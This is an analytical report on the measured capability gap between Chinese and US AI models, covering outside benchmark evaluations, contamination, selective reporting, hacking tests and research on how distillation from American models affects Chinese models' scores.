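Companies choose which benchmark results to publish when they announce a model. Outside evaluators can guard against selective reporting by picking the tests themselves. They can also guard against contamination by using held-out tests, whose questions stay private so that developers cannot train on them. A model can score lower on an outsider's public test than on the benchmarks its developer reported without having seen the answers to either, so the difference alone does not prove contamination.

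CAISI has published comparisons of this kind since September 2025, and Britain's AISI has done so for hacking.

### CAISI's first two evaluations

DeepSeek's best model in CAISI's first comparison, V3.1, trailed US models most in hacking and software engineering, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In December, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released in November. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only modestly better than V3.1.

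| Test | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% |

The best Chinese models of late 2025 were close to the American ones at answering exam questions but well behind on computer tasks that take many steps. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025, a set of Stanford mathematics tournament problems, but trailed it by more than 33 points on Cybench. Saturation doesn't explain the contrast, because the deficit in log-odds was also far larger on Cybench (1.4) than on GPQA (0.2). Private questions don't explain it either, since most of these tests are public.

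### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The choice of tests can change the measured gap by months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, where it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but about eight months behind on the nine benchmarks CAISI ran for its May 2026 evaluation.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
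| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
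| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Two of the nine tests were held out: PortBench and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by about 1.5 log-odds on each, compared with 0.4 on SWE-bench Verified. These larger gaps fit the suspicion that Chinese models do worse on questions nobody could train on, but V4 Pro was even further behind (1.6 log-odds) on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the puzzles.

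GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's combined scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio of the odds could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

The only benchmark in the table with such a large ratio is the mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. The next largest ratio is about five, on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Whole-test averages can hide differences, so the true ratio may well be higher than five, but the figure of 14 is based on the assumption that the ratio is the same on every task.

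One of CAISI's charts makes the contrast between the two sets of tests look sharper than it was. It shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the whole suite, including the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro did well.

### GLM-5.2 and the private coding test

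In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older. The drop in the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence of Chinese progress, because CAISI had changed the tests. It had removed ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a hacking test. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both. The exception was hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%.

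CAISI's tables also allow a direct comparison of a public coding test with a private one. The table below combines figures from the two reports, and its last column shows the drop from the public test to the private one.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 0.2 |
| Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% | 0.8 |
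| Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% | 1.5 |

Both Chinese models did much worse on the private test, but so did GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 0.8 log-odds on both tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by only 0.3 on the public test but by 1.6 on the private one. Whether the private test seems to expose a weakness in GLM-5.2 therefore depends on which US model it is compared with.

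The two tests differ in their tasks as well as their secrecy, since models make repairs in one and write a whole program in the other. PortBench is therefore weak evidence that Z.ai inflated its public scores, though it is still good evidence against Z.ai's ranking of GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7.

### Hacking

Measured in months, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, a model four months older. Yet on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. The gap in ability was wide despite the short lag because American models had improved so much in April 2026.

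Britain's AISI reached a similar result with its own tasks. It gave models 70 hacking problems, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, with five attempts at each. AISI reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, a model five months older than V4 Pro.

AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence than the results on the 70 problems because it had fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. It used both kinds of test to estimate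 a gap of four to seven months.

According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got further into the same network and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The gap looks wider on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A buyer of security software would care most about that last stage, which the overall score does not report separately.

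The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

Within about two months, Z.ai had an open-weight model that could do much more. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other evaluators also found a large improvement. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("China's open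 AI GLM-5.3 has more than double its predecessor's attack-code ability").

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint report that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That conclusion is reasonable given how quickly GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview, but it doesn't mean the gap had closed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading models.

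### Other outside tests

Chinese models are also well behind on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months on all but the hardest tier. Kimi K3 later scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which fits this lag, but the comparison is not quite fair because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems.

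METR, an American evaluation group, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. In November 2025, it estimated this length at about 54 minutes for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, with a wide margin of error. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5 was about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had reached roughly 50 minutes, which suggests that Kimi K2 Thinking was about nine months behind. METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its result.

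Some outside tests show a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. In that test, GLM-5.3 used Claude Code, a full set of coding tools, whereas CAISI gives models a simple, generic set.

In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, and a DeepSeek model came second in the world on the firm's cybersecurity test (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, "Chinese AI close on America's heels"). The gap was 18 points on the revised index, which also included a newer American leader. Having outsiders choose the tests doesn't settle the size of the gap, because outsiders' choices differ too.

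### Why scores fall on unfamiliar tests

Contamination is the simplest explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They showed a model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an American model of similar size. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's rate was zero, so it had almost certainly seen MATH-500 in training.

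American models show similar signs of contamination. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, only a description of a software fault, not the code, and asked which file contained the fault. They named the right file in up to 76% of cases on SWE-bench Verified but in at most 53% for software projects outside the benchmark. Some of that difference may come from familiarity with famous projects rather than with the benchmark. Contamination therefore distorts the measured US–China gap only to the extent that one side has more of it, and neither study measured that. Both studies also tested models much older than V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

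Developers can also tune a model to known tests without using the questions, by training it on many tasks of the same kind. This training makes the model better at such tasks, so a private test in the same format would not reveal the tuning. The score drops only when the test uses a different kind of task, as PortBench does. Opus 4.8's score dropped just as much, which suggests that American companies also tune their models this way, or that PortBench is harder for some models than SWE-bench Verified.

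Developers can make the gap look smaller by choosing which accurate results to publish. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind, and DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably explains more of that difference than false scores do. Moonshot left hacking and advanced mathematics out of its results for Kimi K3, and outside testers later found the model well behind in hacking and on FrontierMath. But an omission doesn't prove that a model is weak in that area, since Z.ai also published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found a smaller gap in hacking than overall.

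A company may also have put less training into some skills than others. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the later stages in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of work. If so, more post-training removed much of GLM-5.2's weakness in building attacks within months, and the base model was not the limit. Z.ai says the hacking ability developed faster than it expected, which suggests that the ability was a by-product of training on coding. Distillation could also leave a model with uneven skills, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested.

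The last explanation is the test setup. CAISI tried to rule out technical faults by downloading the Chinese models' weights and running them on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend. That avoids poor outside hosting, but it doesn't give the models the tools they were trained with.

If contamination or tuning explains the difference between the developer's scores and the outsider's, the developer's scores overstate what the model can do. If the cause is narrow training, the developer's scores are accurate for the skills they cover, and the developer may be able to catch up quickly in other skills, as Z.ai did in hacking. If the cause is the test setup, the outsider's scores are too low.

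### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees it, used its first results to warn against foreign AI. However, CAISI has also published findings that don't suit that message, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's short lag behind American models in hacking. AISI used its own tasks and matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model as CAISI did. AISI is part of an allied government and sometimes works with CAISI, so its result is useful but not fully independent confirmation.

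Outsiders cannot check the private tests, whose questions are withheld to keep them out of training data. When CAISI published the V4 Pro results, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench, so readers had to trust that the tasks were fair. Most of CAISI's results for V4 Pro do not have this problem, because seven of the nine benchmarks were public, including the hacking puzzles on which the model trailed most.

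CAISI responds to the charge of cherry-picking by saying it fixed its suite of tests in advance. The suite could still favor American strengths, because CAISI already knew from two earlier evaluations that Chinese models did worst at hacking and software engineering. But a security agency would want to test those areas anyway.

CAISI's equal weighting of its five areas also affects the measured gap. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each in the V4 Pro evaluation, so those two tests made up 40% of the total, while each of the three mathematics tests made up less than 7%. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and lost on the other five. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine percentages and by 7.7 in an average of the five areas. The comparison shows that weighting the areas equally favors Opus 4.6, although CAISI's combined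 score is not an average of percentages. Weighting all nine tests equally would not obviously be better, because a third of the total would then come from mathematics tests that were close to saturation.

CAISI also limits how much text a model may read and write on each task. It allowed one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles and half a million for SWE-bench Verified, with input tokens counting for less than output tokens. Equal limits put models that need more tokens to reach an answer at a disadvantage. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast the frontier appears to move.

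Equal token limits also don't account for price. AISI estimates that an attempt at "The Last Ones" with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the same money, V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts. An equal-cost comparison might therefore show a smaller gap, at least on tasks where the user can recognize a successful attempt. But larger token limits alone may not help Chinese models catch up. When AISI raised the limit on its separate hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, each Chinese model matched the same American model as before.

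## How training on another model's outputs raises scores

Distillation makes the capability gap look too small only if it raises the student model's test scores more than it improves the student's performance on other tasks. Since 2023, researchers have measured what student models learn from teacher models, mostly using models far smaller than the leading American and Chinese ones. The results depend mainly on how many kinds of tasks the training data covers.

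### Learning from probabilities, text and grades

Three Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to replace a group of large models with a single small one. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives the example of an image classifier that, for one picture, put the chance of a dog at 30%, a cat at 20%, a cow at 5% and a car at 0.5%. A smaller model trained on these probabilities learns that dogs look more like cats than cars, which it would not learn from the label "dog" alone.

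Language models make a similar prediction for every token they write. Suppose the teacher gives each possible next token v the probability p_T(v), and the student gives it p_S(v). Classic distillation adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v), summed over all tokens v.

A rival that uses a company's commercial service sees only the token w that the teacher wrote, so it can train the student only to reduce −ln p_S(w). If the teacher samples tokens from its own probabilities, this loss equals, on average, the loss computed from the full probabilities. Training on text therefore pushes the student in the same direction on average, but with more noise, so the rival needs more examples.

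Companies also hide much of the most useful training text, the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hiding it may not be enough to prevent distillation, because *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models still gained from the summaries that companies show instead.

A rival can also use the teacher without copying its answers. It can have the teacher grade the student's answers against a list of criteria, write new practice questions, or clean up existing data. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that most distillation is this last kind of work, which he considers fairly harmless.

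### Why the student still has to practice

Some distillation is accidental. DeepSeek trained the base model behind V3 and R1 on web pages and e-books, and its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Deliberate distillation mostly comes later, when a developer fine-tunes the base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

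The method DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning shows what a teacher's examples can and can't do. The model attempts each problem 16 times and gets a reward r for each attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempt i more or less likely depending on its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%.

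The teacher's attempts can't replace the student's own in reinforcement learning, because the method works by comparing the things the student tends to do to see which work better. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, so a rival that uses distillation still has to do that computation.

After fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, an early version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. It also raised the score of R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

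R1-Zero might still have benefited from the OpenAI answers in its base model's training data. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model existed. Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% with reinforcement learning alone, while its ordinary version scored 7.9%. A model can therefore learn to reason without a teacher model, although this one was too small to reason well.

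### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher, fine-tuning several open-weight models on 800,000 of its answers with no reinforcement learning afterward. Epoch AI describes these student models as having had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on written samples. A rival would train in much the same way, but most rivals would not have the teacher's complete reasoning, which DeepSeek had.

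The table shows DeepSeek's results for four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The last three rows are for comparison. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero started from the same base model as the largest student but was trained with reinforcement learning instead of on a teacher model's outputs.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
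| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

The largest student scored about 0.4 log-odds below R1 on each of the three tests, so no one skill transferred much better than the others. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the student and R1 used similar amounts of computation per token.

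The smallest student, a model small enough to run on a phone, lost much more. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that a model would get by guessing. Its odds of answering a GPQA question correctly were half those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in mid-2024, but its odds of solving an AIME problem were about four times GPT-4o's. It would therefore have ranked above GPT-4o in a comparison that tested only mathematics.

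The distilled model's lead over Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning instead, was again largest in mathematics and smallest in science. It was 1.1 log-odds on AIME, 0.7 on LiveCodeBench and 0.3 on GPQA. Reasoning at length helps most in competition mathematics, and a student model can learn to do it from a teacher's text. Science questions also require facts, which a small model has less room to store.

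DeepSeek concluded that distillation took less compute than reinforcement learning and worked better for small models. That conclusion depended partly on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, since *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer method beat distillation on the same base model.

### How much computing power it saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI used models trained on R1's outputs to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. To match those models' scores without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much computing power for pretraining on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively estimated a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills, and doubted that this could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

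The evidence for the broad estimate is thin. One example is Olmo 3, an American open model that outperformed the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, the same win rate that the American lead on Arena implied in March 2026. Yet the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, often those that require recalling facts.

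In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured the savings more systematically. They trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and recorded how well each student predicted ordinary text. Distillation saved computing power if a teacher already existed and the length of the student's training stayed under a limit that rose with the student's size. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training did at least as well. On this evidence, distillation helps a developer reach a given level sooner but doesn't raise the highest level the model can reach.

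Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it closely. Some students predicted text better than their teachers. These results come from classic distillation during pretraining, where the student learns from the teacher's full output probabilities, so a rival that sees only the teacher's text would probably benefit less.

A developer that wants to improve one skill needs very little data. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites earlier work in which about 1,000 good examples of written reasoning greatly improved a model's mathematics, but warns that such small sets may not help in other subjects. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues trained a model on fewer than 920 examples, and it beat models trained only with reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Distillation can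 Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), found that the student model closely copied R1's writing style but had probably learned more than surface patterns.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the base model must already have known most of what it needed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating two things a test score can reflect: how often a model solves a problem on the first try, and whether it can solve the problem at all, given 256 tries.

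One study compared a small model with two distilled versions of it. DeepSeek's version was trained on 800,000 answers from R1. The other was trained on a teacher model's answers only to questions the small model could already sometimes solve, so it learned ways of reasoning but little new knowledge. Both versions got more answers right on the first try than the small model did. When given many tries, only DeepSeek's version could solve meaningfully more problems, and the other got worse at the hardest ones.

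*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a distilled model could solve problems that its base model could not solve even in many tries, whereas reinforcement learning mostly made the base model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Distillation can therefore add real ability, provided the teacher's answers contain something new to the student.

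### Do scores rise more than ability?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues made an earlier version of the White House memorandum's claim that distilled models look more capable than they are. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

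Benchmark scores for general knowledge, factual recall and programming, by contrast, stayed flat or fell, however much imitation data the researchers added. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and the raters missed their factual errors. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding data.

In 2023, broad imitation misled human raters without raising benchmark scores, but imitation aimed at one test did raise the score on that test. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on them improved sharply on that test and came close to ChatGPT's score.

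The models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 27 times as much text as in the 2023 study, including the reasoning behind each answer. Their benchmark scores rose, so the 2023 result no longer describes what distillation can do. More recent studies have examined whether such gains carry over to tasks outside the training material.

Developers can avoid some of these losses by using a lower learning rate, so that each training step changes the student only slightly. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled models with 8 billion parameters into models with 1 billion, each time on one kind of reasoning task, and tested the students on seven unrelated benchmarks before and after. At a low learning rate, a student's average on the unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times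 as high, it fell by 11 to 14 points. Yet under one common training objective, students scored 71–73% on the practiced task at both rates. Two students can therefore tie on the practiced task while one averages more than ten points lower on the unrelated benchmarks.

Piskorz and colleagues also tried letting the student write its own attempts while the teacher supplied probabilities for each token. Students trained this way did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. A rival without access to the teacher's probabilities can't use this method.

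Narrow distillation also leaves unrelated scores roughly unchanged. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) taught small models to carry out multi-step tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's examples, one of these models, Qwen3-4B, still averaged 66.2% on four general benchmarks, though its MMLU score slipped from 72.7% to 71.8%. Such training would look like broad progress on an index made up largely of agentic tests but would hardly change a model's score on an index of general knowledge.

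Distillation sometimes fails even on the tasks it targets. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that it gave little or no benefit, or did harm, on four of 15 reasoning tasks in one set of experiments and five of 15 in another.

In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), the teacher succeeded on 20 of 44 tasks unlike those in training. A student with 8 billion parameters succeeded about half as often, on nine tasks in one run and 11 in another. This gap is weaker evidence of shallow learning than it looks, because the student had learned from only 37 examples and a model that small would probably trail on familiar tasks too.

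Other evidence suggests that student models do more than memorize. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pretraining improved predictions of unfamiliar text by up to 8.9%, compared with 4.3% for text like the training data. If the students had only memorized that data, they should have improved more on the familiar text.

People had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's o1 to train R1. The two models scored almost the same on AIME 2024, 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek then tested both on a 15-problem paper from AIME 2025, which came out after R1 was trained. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0. If copying inflated R1's score on the older problems, it did so by less than one problem in 15, at least in this kind of mathematics.

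*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that two models with equal scores may differ in how they use tools, how they handle rare cases and whether they admit uncertainty, so no such comparison can settle the matter. This is a good reason to test distilled models more widely, but it applies to any two models with the same score, whether or not one learned from the other.

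### Students that beat their supposed teachers

GLM 5.1 was allegedly trained on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs, yet it beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's ten private security flaws. This is the clearest counterexample to the White House's claim. Lebovic also tested several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen 3.6 Plus, also allegedly trained on Opus 4.6's outputs, regularly beat Opus 4.6. A much smaller Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat it on some of the ten flaws.

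The previous generation of models fit the White House's claim about distilled models. Qwen 3.5 scored well on public benchmarks but very badly on Lebovic's private test. Lebovic concluded that the claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently.

A student can outperform its teacher in several ways. The developer can have the teacher attempt each problem many times and keep only the correct solutions. R1 answers AIME problems correctly in 79.8% of attempts, but it finds a correct answer to 90.0% of the problems when given 64 attempts at each, so a student could train on correct solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong. The developer can also combine several teachers, or continue training the student with reinforcement learning after it has used all the teacher's examples.

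Lebovic's result covers only ten scenarios, and nobody outside Z.ai can be sure how much GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6. Larger tests by CAISI and UK AISI suggest that GLM-5.2, the next version, is roughly level with Opus 4.6 in hacking rather than better. That is still enough to contradict the memorandum on hacking. If Z.ai did distill Opus 4.6, its models matched the original on most of these tasks, including tasks that Z.ai could not have seen.

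### How far distillation distorts the measured gap

When scores rose more than general ability in these studies, the cause was usually narrow training material. Reinforcement learning without a teacher can have the same effect. R1-Zero, which was trained this way, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, twice V3's score. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, it scored 12.2% and V3 scored 49.6%, probably in part because R1-Zero was bad at following instructions.

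Distillation makes it easier to train a model to score well on one kind of test, since a developer may need only a thousand examples from a better model. The distortion would look the same as that from other benchmark tuning, with the model doing well on familiar kinds of tasks and badly on unfamiliar ones. Adding a separate correction for distillation would therefore count the same error twice.

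The laboratory results probably also overstate how much the leading Chinese models lose. Most of the students were far smaller than their teachers, and many had no reinforcement learning afterward. Kimi K3 may be larger than the American models it competes with. Kim and colleagues ran the experiment closest to that situation, using a teacher and a student of the same size. Reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score on unseen mathematics problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the improved model's answers, and the copy scored 74.2%.

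## How much of China's catch-up distillation explains

Chinese companies almost certainly trained models on the outputs of American ones, but nobody has measured how much of their progress this explains. American companies have counted the exchanges with their models that they believe Chinese labs collected, and analysts have tried to infer the effect from computing power and from the dates when Chinese scores rose. The best evidence would come from watching how Chinese models progress after their developers lose access to American outputs, which may have begun in late 2026.

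### The accusations and the replies

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking the model reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, as Interconnects recounts. In a February 12, 2026 memo, OpenAI told the House select committee on China about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to TechInformed.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified Moonshot partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million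 exchanges, Tom's Hardware reported.

The White House made its own accusation in Kratsios's April memorandum. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai by name. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but did not estimate by how much.

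Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight came out after R1, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, such as V3.1. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to the R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

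The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, which supports Lambert's view that Fable 5 came too late to have contributed much.

Chinese documents provide evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on American accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The review supports the claim that the practice is common, but doesn't show how much the leading models gained from it.

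China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But most of its reply defended distillation as a common, neutral technique rather than denying that Chinese companies had used the outputs of American models. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, since some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

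In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) also describes borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Chinese developers permit this by publishing their weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese labs of doing.

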